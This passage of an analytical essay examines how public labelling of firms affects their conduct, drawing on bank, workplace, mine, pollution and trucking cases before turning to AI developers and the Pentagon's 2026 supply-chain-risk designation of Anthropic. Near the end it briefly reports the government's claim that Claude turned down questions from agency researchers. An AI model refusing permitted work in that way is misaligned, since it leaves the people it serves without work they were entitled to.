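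Degryse and colleagues attribute the lending cuts to closer supervision rather than the extra capital requirement. Banks that could expect a small requirement reduced their lending to a given company by 6.5%, while those that could expect a large one showed no significant change. If the cost of capital had caused the cuts, banks facing the large requirement should have cut lending more. They inferred the role of supervision by elimination, since they didn't measure how closely supervisors watched each bank, but it fits other evidence that banks lend less to risky companies when supervision tightens.

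The effect on total credit seems to fade over a longer period. In *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, Behn and Schramm (2020) used similar data for 2010–2018 and found no change in overall credit supply, but a substantial fall in the riskiness of listed banks' loans. They also found that the gap between the interest rates charged by listed and other banks had narrowed, which they take as indirect evidence that the funding subsidy had shrunk. That contradicts Violon and colleagues' conclusion about deposits. The two papers agree more on risk, since neither found the reckless lending that an implicit guarantee might encourage.

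There is little evidence that listed banks lower their scores permanently. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, tested whether 40 banks slowed the annual growth of their activities when their scores were close to triggering a higher buffer. Their main analysis found a significant slowdown in only one of the formula's twelve indicators, securities held for trading or sale. Even if the buffer had no effect, twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result. Banks may manage their scores at year-end without making their business much safer over time.

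Averages can also hide opposite responses. Migueis and Peirce cite work by Goel and colleagues, who found that less profitable banks shrank in response to higher requirements while profitable ones kept becoming more important to the financial system. A profitable bank can accept the cost of the buffer rather than shrink.

All these studies measure indicators or conduct. The list is meant to prevent failures that damage the rest of the economy, but these are too rare to compare statistically. If each of 30 listed banks had a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, the expected number of failures in a decade would be 1.5, or 0.75 if designation halved the risk, and one failure would be unsurprising in either case.

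At least one designated firm has failed seriously. Credit Suisse had been on the list from the start, and at the end of 2022 its top-quality capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, comfortably above its requirement. Customers lost trust in the bank and withdrew their money anyway, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS with large public guarantees. The capital probably made the rescue cheaper.

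### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Workplace injuries are much more common than bank failures, so researchers can measure harm as well as conduct. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted standard rules for issuing press releases about workplaces that broke safety laws. Its regional offices would send one to local newspapers and the trade press if an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

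In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) compared what happened after fines just above and just below these cut-offs. OSHA told its own staff about the cut-offs but not the public, so employers had no obvious reason to bargain for a fine just below them.

Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73%. Inspectors also made fewer visits prompted by serious accidents, which suggests that fewer workers were badly hurt. By comparison, earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28–48%.

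Johnson equated one press release with 40 or more additional inspections in the draft, and with 210 in the published version (Johnson 2020). OSHA and the state agencies inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces each year, so even by the lower figure, publicity seems to achieve a lot for little effort. But the gap between the two figures shows how much such conversions depend on the method.

Violations are an imperfect indicator of safety because inspectors record them only at the workplaces they visit, as Johnson explains in an appendix. Suppose half the workplaces in a town have no violations and half have four. Random inspections would find an average of two. If a news story prompted more workers to complain, inspectors might visit only the workplaces with violations and find an average of four, although nothing had become more dangerous. If they instead spent more time at those without violations,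 the average would fall without any improvement in safety. The accident data are more convincing because inspectors visit after a death or several hospitalisations regardless of press coverage.

After the publicity, workplaces improved in areas where unions were strong, even if their own staff weren't unionised, but showed no improvement where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers acted because informed workers could demand safer conditions or higher pay. If the press releases had only reminded managers that OSHA existed, employers in both kinds of area should have responded. But unions may also help workers report violations, so fear of inspection could still be part of the explanation.

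In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association warns that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. The results are strong evidence that naming one firm can make others safer, but they provide little evidence about how naming affects the named firm, because it was also inspected, fined and ordered to correct its violations.

### Mine-safety records in company accounts

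Disclosure rules for American mines make it possible to test the effect of publicity without new safety standards. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, required companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' serious safety violations in their financial reports. A company must also file a special notice within four business days if inspectors order workers out of a mine because of imminent danger.

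The government had published the same records on its website since 2000, but few people looked at them, and it was hard to tell which parent company owned which mine. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines owned by 151 registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. They measured how each mine changed over time.

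The covered mines had 11% fewer violations per hour of inspection than the other mines. Minor violations fell too, though they should have increased if inspectors had been reclassifying serious violations as minor ones to spare companies the publicity.

Christensen and colleagues found that injuries fell by 13%. They counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, because workers and managers can more easily hide minor injuries. The typical rate was about 1.45 injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. At a mine with 1,000 workers, a 13% reduction would prevent about two such injuries a year.

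The improvement seems to have slowed production. Coal mined per hour of work fell by 7.1% at covered mines relative to others. Christensen and colleagues assume that a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons of coal an hour, worth $50 a ton, so wages are 12.5% of revenue. A 7.1% rise in wage costs would therefore equal about 0.9% of revenue. The lower output per hour also makes it less likely that the companies only improved their paperwork.

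Investors probably contributed to the pressure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% over two days when a company filed an imminent-danger notice, although this estimate is only weakly significant. They fell by 2% after a company's first notice and by much less after later ones. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Before 2010, similar orders that appeared only on the government's website had no detectable effect on share prices.

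The main rival explanation is that mines reacted to the disaster. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18–80% in the second year after a disaster, while productivity falls by 11%. If registered companies owned more of the mines near Upper Big Branch, the reaction to the explosion would look like an effect of the disclosure rule.

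Christensen and colleagues found that registered companies' mines and other mines responded alike after two accidents in West Virginia in 2006 led to a safety law covering every mine. The two groups also had similar trends before 2010, and matching mines by size and type barely changed the results. The researchers found no sign that registered companies were selling their most dangerous mines to private owners, which would have moved the injuries without preventing them. Publicity is therefore the most plausible cause, but the disclosure law covered every registered mine owner, not only the dangerous ones.

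### Pollution ratings and registers

Private ratings can also put pressure on firms. In a 2010 paper, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies rated by KLD, a research firm that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had recently expanded its coverage, so many companies got an environmental rating for the first time without having done anything to prompt it. Those with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none.

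KLD could not fine or inspect anyone, so concern for their reputation must have driven much of the companies' response. But the response was strongest in heavily regulated industries, where a bad rating might also attract officials' attention, and among companies with low-cost ways to improve. The study used emissions figures that the companies reported to the government.

In 1995 Indonesia's government launched PROPER, a programme that rated factories by colour on how well they controlled water pollution: gold and green for going beyond the law, blue for complying, red for falling short and black for making little or no effort. In June that year officials publicly named only the few green factories. They told the others their ratings privately and gave them until December to improve before publishing the full list.

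Some factories moved out of the black category before the deadline, so the threat of publication alone had an effect. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah later compared rated factories with unrated ones and estimated that the programme reduced water pollution per unit of output by about a third. Factories with poor records improved the most.

The programme influenced factories through information as well as publicity. When another team surveyed factory managers, many said they valued the programme because they learned from it how much their own plants polluted and how to reduce it. Officials had to collect and check that information before they could rate any plant. A government that published colour ratings without measuring pollution would probably get a smaller improvement.

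The American Toxics Release Inventory shows how unreliable self-reported figures can be. Since 1987, it has required many industrial sites to report their yearly releases of listed chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most when the first figures came out in 1989 later reduced their reported emissions more than their rivals. Total reported releases also fell sharply in the following years.

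Some of that fall occurred because sites no longer had to report their releases. A site must report a chemical only if it handles more than a certain amount, usually 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds and releases 5,000. The next year it processes 24,000 and releases 4,600. It no longer has to report, so the public total falls by 5,000 pounds, although the actual release falls by only 400. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

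Changes to the rules also distort comparisons over time. The government nearly doubled the list of chemicals in the mid-1990s and later added industries such as metal mining and electricity generation, which made total reported releases jump. Researchers can avoid this by following only the chemicals and industries covered throughout, but they can't as easily correct for companies that change how they estimate their releases. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. Companies had reported large reductions in lead and nitric acid, but the monitors did not record comparable drops.

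### When the danger moves to firms without the label

Making a designated firm safer may not make the public safer. Research that Migueis and Peirce cite found that American banks with larger buffers lent less to companies, but the companies borrowed from other banks instead, so the total amount of risky lending may have changed little. The shift can still be an improvement if the new lenders are easier to wind up when they fail.

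Production can move in the same way. In 2006 China's government chose about 1,000 of the country's largest industrial energy users and gave each an energy-saving target. Researchers led by Qiaoyi Chen and Zhao Chen found that these firms cut their output instead of becoming more efficient, and that their owners shifted some production to related companies the programme didn't cover. Measuring only the chosen firms' energy use would therefore have overstated the savings.

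Designation can also draw inspectors away from other firms. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve moved supervisors towards the largest banks. In a 2022 study of supervisors' working hours, Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend estimate that this shift raised average risk across all banks, because risk rose more at the smaller banks than it fell at the larger ones.

Concentrating supervision on large banks can be sensible even if more banks fail as a result. Suppose extra supervision prevents one failure at a large bank that would have cost $100 billion, but the lack of it elsewhere allows ten failures that cost $1 billion each. Nine more banks fail, but the damage is $90 billion lower. Whether the policy made banking safer depends on whether one counts failures or losses, which is a reason to measure harm whenever possible.

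### What would count as safer conduct by an AI developer?

The easiest indicator for a frontier AI developer is whether it has published a safety framework. This says little about the effect of the law, because several leading developers published frameworks before any law required them, and a covered company that adds one may change nothing else. Better evidence of conduct would include whether the developer:

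- tests a model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally, and not only before selling it;
- delays or restricts a model when the results cross a limit it set in advance;
- gives outside testers enough time and access to find serious problems;
- quickly repairs safeguards that someone has shown how to bypass;
- protects its models from theft and its staff from retaliation when they report dangers.

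Each can become a mere indicator if the developer chooses how to measure it. A company can delay a release for commercial reasons and call it caution, or set its danger limit so high that no model ever reaches it.

Incident reports are a poor measure of harm in a law's early years. Suppose a developer has 20 serious incidents in the year before the law and discloses five. The next year it has 12 and reports them all, as the law requires. Reported incidents more than double even though the actual number falls by 40%. Models also become more capable and more widely used, so total harm could rise even if every developer took more care.

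It is too early to show convincingly whether the legal triggers changed any of this. California's duties began in January 2026 and New York's begin in January 2027, so researchers have little or no time after the change to compare with earlier years. Developers above and below the revenue threshold also differ too much for a clean comparison. A team of academics has scored leading developers' transparency since 2023, which provides a record from before these laws, but the team has revised its questions since then, and the scores mainly measure what companies disclose.

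A more informative test would have the same outside evaluators attack the safeguards of each new model with an equal budget of time and money. They would record how often they obtained dangerous help and how long the developer took to fix each weakness. If covered developers improved faster than before and others didn't, that would be evidence of safer conduct. Evaluators would have to start before a developer crossed the threshold, since nobody can measure its earlier repair times afterwards.

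## Does it matter whether the names are public?

An outside evaluator could publish how quickly each AI developer repairs its safeguards, or share the results only with the developer and its regulator. Regulators who single out firms must also choose whether to publish their findings.

Publicity helps because regulators can't apply all the pressure themselves. Workers, customers and investors can act on a published name, as they seem to have done after OSHA's press releases and the mine-safety disclosures. They can also check whether the regulator pursued a problem, which they can't do if supervisors keep their warnings private.

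One argument for keeping the names secret is that it prevents panic. Suppose a bank has $20 million in cash and $88 million in loans, and owes its depositors $100 million, so it is solvent by $8 million. Then a regulator names it as risky and depositors withdraw $50 million. The bank pays out its cash and raises the other $30 million by selling loans in a hurry at 70 cents on the dollar. It has to sell almost $43 million of loans, and the loss of nearly $13 million makes it insolvent. Even a depositor who thought the bank was sound would have been wise to withdraw early. A factory with unsafe machines is different, because losing customers doesn't make the machines more dangerous.

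The other argument against publishing names is that firms are less likely to volunteer bad news or ask for help if they expect to read about it in the newspaper. This applies in every industry, since all regulators rely on firms for information.

### The loan lists of 1932

In February 1932, during the Great Depression, the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), which lent to struggling banks. The RFC kept its borrowers' names secret and sent messages in code. In July Congress required monthly reports of new borrowers, but President Hoover was assured that the names would stay confidential. South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released a list to the press on 22 August anyway (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017, *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*).

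Trimble had only the names of banks whose loans the RFC had approved between 21 and 31 July, so banks approved earlier stayed off the first list. No bank could have planned for this cutoff. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), the economist Sriya Anbil used it to compare listed and unlisted banks, and found that depositors withdrew more from the banks on the lists. An earlier draft of her paper put the loss at 5–7% of the ratio of deposits to assets, according to Vossmeyer's *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (2016).

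The 2017 paper also reports that the effect on the first banks Trimble named faded once he had named others. This finding deserves less weight because it does not appear in the abstract of the published version, Anbil (2018).

Some depositors had a sound reason to withdraw their money. In its first year, the RFC took a bank's best and most liquid assets as collateral, which left less for depositors and other creditors if the bank failed. What Anbil calls stigma is therefore probably partly a reaction to the label and partly to real news about the bank.

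Publication also made banks less willing to ask for help. Vossmeyer counted applications to the RFC from banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. New applicants fell from 3.45 a day before publication to 0.60 a day between publication and the start of federal deposit insurance in 1934. Total applications, including repeats and renewals, fell only from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because banks that already had loans kept applying. The RFC rejected about the same share of applications as before, so fear of rejection doesn't explain the change.

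New applications might have slowed anyway, since many of the neediest banks had presumably applied in the first few months. But in Vossmeyer's statistical model, which accounts for the previous day's applications, most of the drop comes at the August publication and very little at the July law. Publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by an estimated 23 percentage points.

Some banks could also borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which kept its borrowers' names secret. Anbil and Vossmeyer studied 325 banks in the south-east that could use either lender. The two lenders' borrowers had looked much alike at the end of 1931. After Trimble's first list, 67 banks that had borrowed from the RFC stopped, and some of them moved to the window. The banks that kept borrowing from the RFC then cut safe assets as a share of total assets by 9 percentage points, while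 those at the window maintained their share. An RFC loan had become a worse sign about a bank than it was when all loans were secret.

The banks on Trimble's lists did worst. Their loan portfolios shrank by 15.3 percentage points relative to those of banks that used only the window. They were also 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC again, perhaps because they needed the money and their borrowing was already public.

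Not everyone agrees that publication did harm. Vossmeyer notes that Joseph Mason found positive effects in 2001, using data on Federal Reserve member banks. Some depositors may have been reassured to learn that the government had examined a bank and decided to support it.

New York tried the opposite policy a year later. After the national bank holiday of March 1933, the state's regulators suspended the publication of state-chartered banks' balance sheets for two years. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that these banks lost significantly fewer deposits in 1933 than nationally chartered banks, which still had to publish. The two groups behaved alike in 1934, once deposit insurance had begun, so the difference probably did not come from a lasting feature of state banks. Secrecy seems to have helped mainly while depositors could lose their money.

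### What banks paid to stay anonymous

The discount window still had a bad reputation when the financial crisis began in 2007. The Federal Reserve didn't announce who borrowed from it, but banks worried that someone would find out. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning similar loans through the new Term Auction Facility. In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) used the auctions to measure how much banks would pay to avoid the window.

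The same banks could borrow through the auction or the window against the same collateral, but they could repay only window loans early. Suppose the window charged 2.5%. A bank could bid 2.4% at auction and, if it lost, borrow from the window. A bank that bid 2.9% risked paying up to 2.9% for a loan it could have had at 2.5%. Unless it had made a mistake, it must have disliked the window for some reason other than the price.

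Armantier and colleagues studied the bids of 185 banks in 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008. Of these bids, 56% were above the window's rate, by an average of 0.44 percentage points. Just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the average premium was 1.43 points. On a $1 billion loan for 28 days, those premiums come to about $340,000 and $1.1 million. Mistakes can't explain many of these bids, since 38 banks bid above the window's rate in every auction they entered.

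Banks may also avoid the discount window because it is expensive. Scott's *Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window* cites research noting that the Federal Reserve deliberately charges a penalty rate there, which is a good reason to doubt that low borrowing alone proves stigma. But the penalty rate doesn't explain why banks offered to pay even more at auction.

The discount window's secrecy was imperfect. Every week, the Federal Reserve published total lending for each of its twelve districts, and a sudden jump in a small district could reveal who had borrowed. Consistent with this, Armantier and colleagues found that banks outside New York were more likely to avoid the window.

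Borrowing at the auctions revealed less about a bank's condition. Each fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, so no bank stood out. The winners also waited three days for their money, which a bank close to collapse could hardly do. Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, model banks' borrowing decisions to study why the two programmes had such different reputations despite having the same borrowing requirements.

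### Why bank ratings stay confidential

American examiners rate every bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market movements, and give it an overall rating. The regulators keep these ratings secret and forbid banks to reveal their own, even good ones. If strong banks could advertise a 1, depositors would assume that any bank that stayed silent had a bad rating. In 2005 the regulators reminded banks that they could not tell insurers their ratings either, because some insurers had been asking for them before selling liability cover for directors.

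Regulators want to prevent runs and to keep bankers talking frankly to examiners. There is some evidence that runs are a real danger. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2017), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, used daily account records from a US bank that failed after the financial crisis. Depositors with more than the insured amount left after bad regulatory news, while government guarantees reduced the outflow. This was only one bank, and it was already failing. Evidence on frankness is much harder to find, because nobody records the problems that bankers would have admitted under different rules.

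Published ratings could also mislead people if they were out of date. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in 1998 that a model based on banks' public accounts usually predicted failure better than a rating more than two quarters old.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 shows a drawback of secrecy. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings about its safety and soundness when it failed, roughly three times as many as similar banks, and investors and depositors learned this only afterwards. Publishing the findings a year earlier might have set off the same run sooner, but it might also have embarrassed managers into fixing the problems or supervisors into insisting that they do so.

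The secrecy has limits, because regulators publish their formal enforcement orders, which name the bank. Every quarter, the agency that insures deposits also publishes the number and total assets of "problem banks" (those rated 4 or 5), without naming them. Outsiders can therefore see whether the industry is getting weaker, and a sudden jump in total assets could point to a very large bank.

### Why Congress hid truck companies' safety scores

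In December 2010 the US agency that regulates trucking began publishing new safety scores for trucking companies. It used roadside inspections and crash records to rank each company against similar ones in categories such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. Shippers and freight brokers used the scores to choose companies, partly because they feared lawsuits if they hired one with a bad score and its truck then hit somebody.

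Many of the scores were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2014 that most companies had too little inspection data for a fair comparison. If a company's trucks have a 20% chance of failing each inspection, there is a 26% chance that they will fail at least two of the first five, which would make the company look at least twice as bad as it is. After 100 inspections, the chance of an error that large is close to zero. Trucking groups also complained that the system counted crashes that weren't the company's fault.

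In December 2015 Congress ordered the agency to hide the rankings of freight companies until it had commissioned an independent study and dealt with the problems. Bus companies' rankings stayed public, presumably because passengers have a stronger claim to a warning. The raw inspection and crash records also stayed public, and inspectors kept using the rankings to decide which companies to check. The agency didn't announce its revised method until November 2024.

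Congress objected to the public label because it was often wrong, a reason that had little to do with panic or candour. That objection no longer applies if the agency can make the label accurate or show how uncertain it is. A ranking of AI developers by their serious incidents would be even less reliable, because the regulator would be comparing perhaps ten companies, each with only a handful of incidents.

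### When every firm has to join

A government can also publish all the names and still protect the weak firms, if it makes the strong ones join them. Economists call this pooling. Suppose 20 out of 100 banks are weak, and the government offers them all money:

| Who takes the money | Members | Weak members | Chance that a member is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weak bank and five strong ones | 25 | 20 | 80% |
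| Every bank | 100 | 20 | 20% |

In the voluntary scheme, the five strong banks have good reason to leave, because people now assume they are probably in trouble. If they leave, only weak banks remain. In the compulsory scheme, a depositor who sees a bank's name on the list learns nothing about whether that bank is weak, since 20% of all banks were weak to begin with.

The US government used this idea on 13 October 2008, when Treasury secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine of the country's largest financial firms. He pressed them all to accept government capital, $125 billion in total, from a rescue fund known as TARP. Some said they didn't need it. Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned the bankers that without all of them "TARP would become stigmatized", according to his later account, which Vossmeyer quotes. Geithner hoped that smaller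 banks would then feel free to apply, and about 700 institutions eventually took capital.

The contribution of pooling is hard to measure because the government announced a guarantee of new bank debt at the same time. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales later estimated that bondholders of Citigroup and the former investment banks gained the most from the plan, while shareholders of JPMorgan Chase, one of the stronger banks, lost. Pooling should produce this pattern because weaker banks benefit from the reputation of the stronger ones.

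The pool lasted only until June 2009, when the Treasury let ten large banks repay $68 billion after the first stress tests. From then on, investors could tell the banks that had left from those that still needed the money. Stigma may also persist when many banks borrow voluntarily. Armantier and colleagues found no evidence that a bank became less worried about using the discount window after more of its peers had used it.

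Gorton and Ordoñez (2016), in *Fighting Crises*, argue that governments fighting a financial crisis should want both secrecy about which banks borrow from them and a stigma on borrowing. If the names are secret, people judge every bank by the average, which the loans have improved. Stigma discourages banks from revealing that they borrowed, which helps keep the names secret.

A list of every large AI developer, like New York's register, would likewise include both the most careful company and the most careless one, so it would not help a customer choose between them. Any stigma would have to come from comparison with companies outside the list, which are mostly smaller developers with weaker models.

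In other respects, AI developers are unlike the banks of 2008. Depositors knew little about each bank's finances, but customers can test AI models themselves and read about each developer's incidents. Losing customers also doesn't make a developer unsafe, although one that depends on constant new investment could run short of money. And the government wanted to hide the differences between banks in 2008, whereas a regulator of AI usually wants the worst developer to face more pressure than the others. A list that treats all developers alike is fair and causes little panic, but outsiders would need other information, such as audit results, to know which ones to pressure.

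### What companies disclose about their own AI risks

Pooling can also happen through language, because readers can't tell which companies have a problem if every company warns about AI in similar words. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

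Something similar had already happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cyber risk were once associated with later breaches. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on such warnings in 2011, companies began to include them regardless of how exposed they were, and the association weakened.

The same has happened in British annual reports. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but they rated only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive on the subject. A substantive report had to describe how the risk arises and give concrete controls or targets, such as the amount the company was spending to make particular systems comply with the EU's AI Act. A warning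 that AI is evolving quickly and might affect the business counted as boilerplate.

The 4.3% figure comes from a strict measure. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counted as vague. Even so, only seven reports in the collection described harm that AI had already caused.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the warnings in the US filings that the companies involved had made before and after. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. When a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share was still 26%.

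Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, such as by damaging the supply of reliable news. US rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to society may not matter to them if it never hurts the company. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

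Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond financial filings to websites and policy documents. They found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies didn't publicly acknowledge any specific AI risk, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000. Among the general-purpose AI developers in their sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The sample excluded several leading developers because their shares aren't publicly traded.

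Fear of criticism could explain some of this vagueness. If a developer describes exactly how its model misbehaved, journalists can report it and lawyers can use it as evidence, while a rival with the same problem can avoid both by writing a vaguer report. But companies may also stay vague to protect commercial secrets, as Saeri and colleagues point out, or because they haven't examined the risk. Outsiders can't tell from the report which reason applies.

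Companies may be overestimating how badly investors will react if they disclose risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies that disclose may differ in other ways that explain this, and a milder reaction from investors doesn't protect a company from public anger. Still, the finding gives companies some reason to publish bad news before somebody else does.

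Compulsory reporting in a standard form would remove much of the penalty for disclosing first. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to publish them. But misalignment, unlike emissions, does not yet have an agreed unit of measurement.

### Between publishing and hiding the names

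Regulators can delay publishing the names. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve now identifies discount-window borrowers about two years after each loan. Depositors have little reason to withdraw their money over a loan the bank repaid long ago, and Congress and researchers can still check whom the Federal Reserve helped. Two years would be too long for AI, since the model concerned might have been replaced several times by then. A practice from security research would suit AI better. Researchers tell a company about a flaw in its software and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the company time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so promptly.

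Regulators can also publish the criteria but not the names, as California does for large frontier developers. Firms can then plan around a known test without being officially labeled in public. How much this hides depends on the industry. Outsiders could not work out which of several thousand banks met a test based on confidential data, but they can already name most of the large frontier developers. Keeping that list secret would mainly protect companies that outsiders had overlooked, which are the ones a public list would be most useful for identifying.

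Regulators can also publish what went wrong without naming the firm. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. California's AI law takes part of this approach by keeping developers' incident reports out of public records and requiring anonymised summaries from 2027. The EU requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require them to tell the public. Anonymity will be weak in AI because there are so few developers that a detailed account of an incident may identify the model.

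Finally, an official list can show which duties a firm has met instead of how risky it is. New York's register is close to this, since a company gets onto it by filing a statement. Firms want to be on such a list, so they have a reason to cooperate, and customers are less likely to read it as a warning. But if nine out of ten developers appear on a list of companies that have passed an audit, the tenth will stand out. That may be what the regulator wants, provided the missing company failed its audit and isn't still waiting for one. Listing the date of each audit, the number of problems found and the time taken to fix them would prevent that confusion and separate the careful companies from those that had barely passed.

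## What has happened to AI companies labelled a risk?

A developer that has filed its paperwork has little reason to mind being on New York's register. The label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in March 2026 is harsher, because it calls the company a risk to national security and bars its products from military work. Several Chinese AI companies have spent years on American lists that limit who may supply or invest in them. These cases are the closest tests so far of how a hostile label affects an AI company, although almost all of them combine the label with a ban on some kind of business.

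### From a contract dispute to a designation

The US military began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for two exceptions, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It didn't want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights, or for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought today's models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

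On 27 February 2026, after the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the announced ban covered all business between defence contractors and Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

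Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The ban that followed was narrower. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in work for the department, according to The National Law Review.

The government's main argument was that the military couldn't rely on Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) gives two examples from the evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates this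 danger even if it means no harm. It also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

Anthropic replied that the designation was a pretext for punishing it, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Some later evidence supports this claim. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the Pentagon hasn't designated OpenAI. The military also used Claude in its operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

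The government can answer both points. The two companies' contracts may differ in who decides whether a particular use is prohibited, and an army that already depends on a product can't always stop using it in the first week of a war. The government has more trouble explaining the order of events. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

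### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
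| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Final ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

The early rulings pointed in the same directions as the later ones. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war.

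In August Lin permanently set aside the first designation. She found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith wasn't an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public statements. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

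The D.C. Circuit interpreted a more loosely worded law. Its majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list of them. The majority's reading could cover ordinary suppliers. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, and so could deny the government access.

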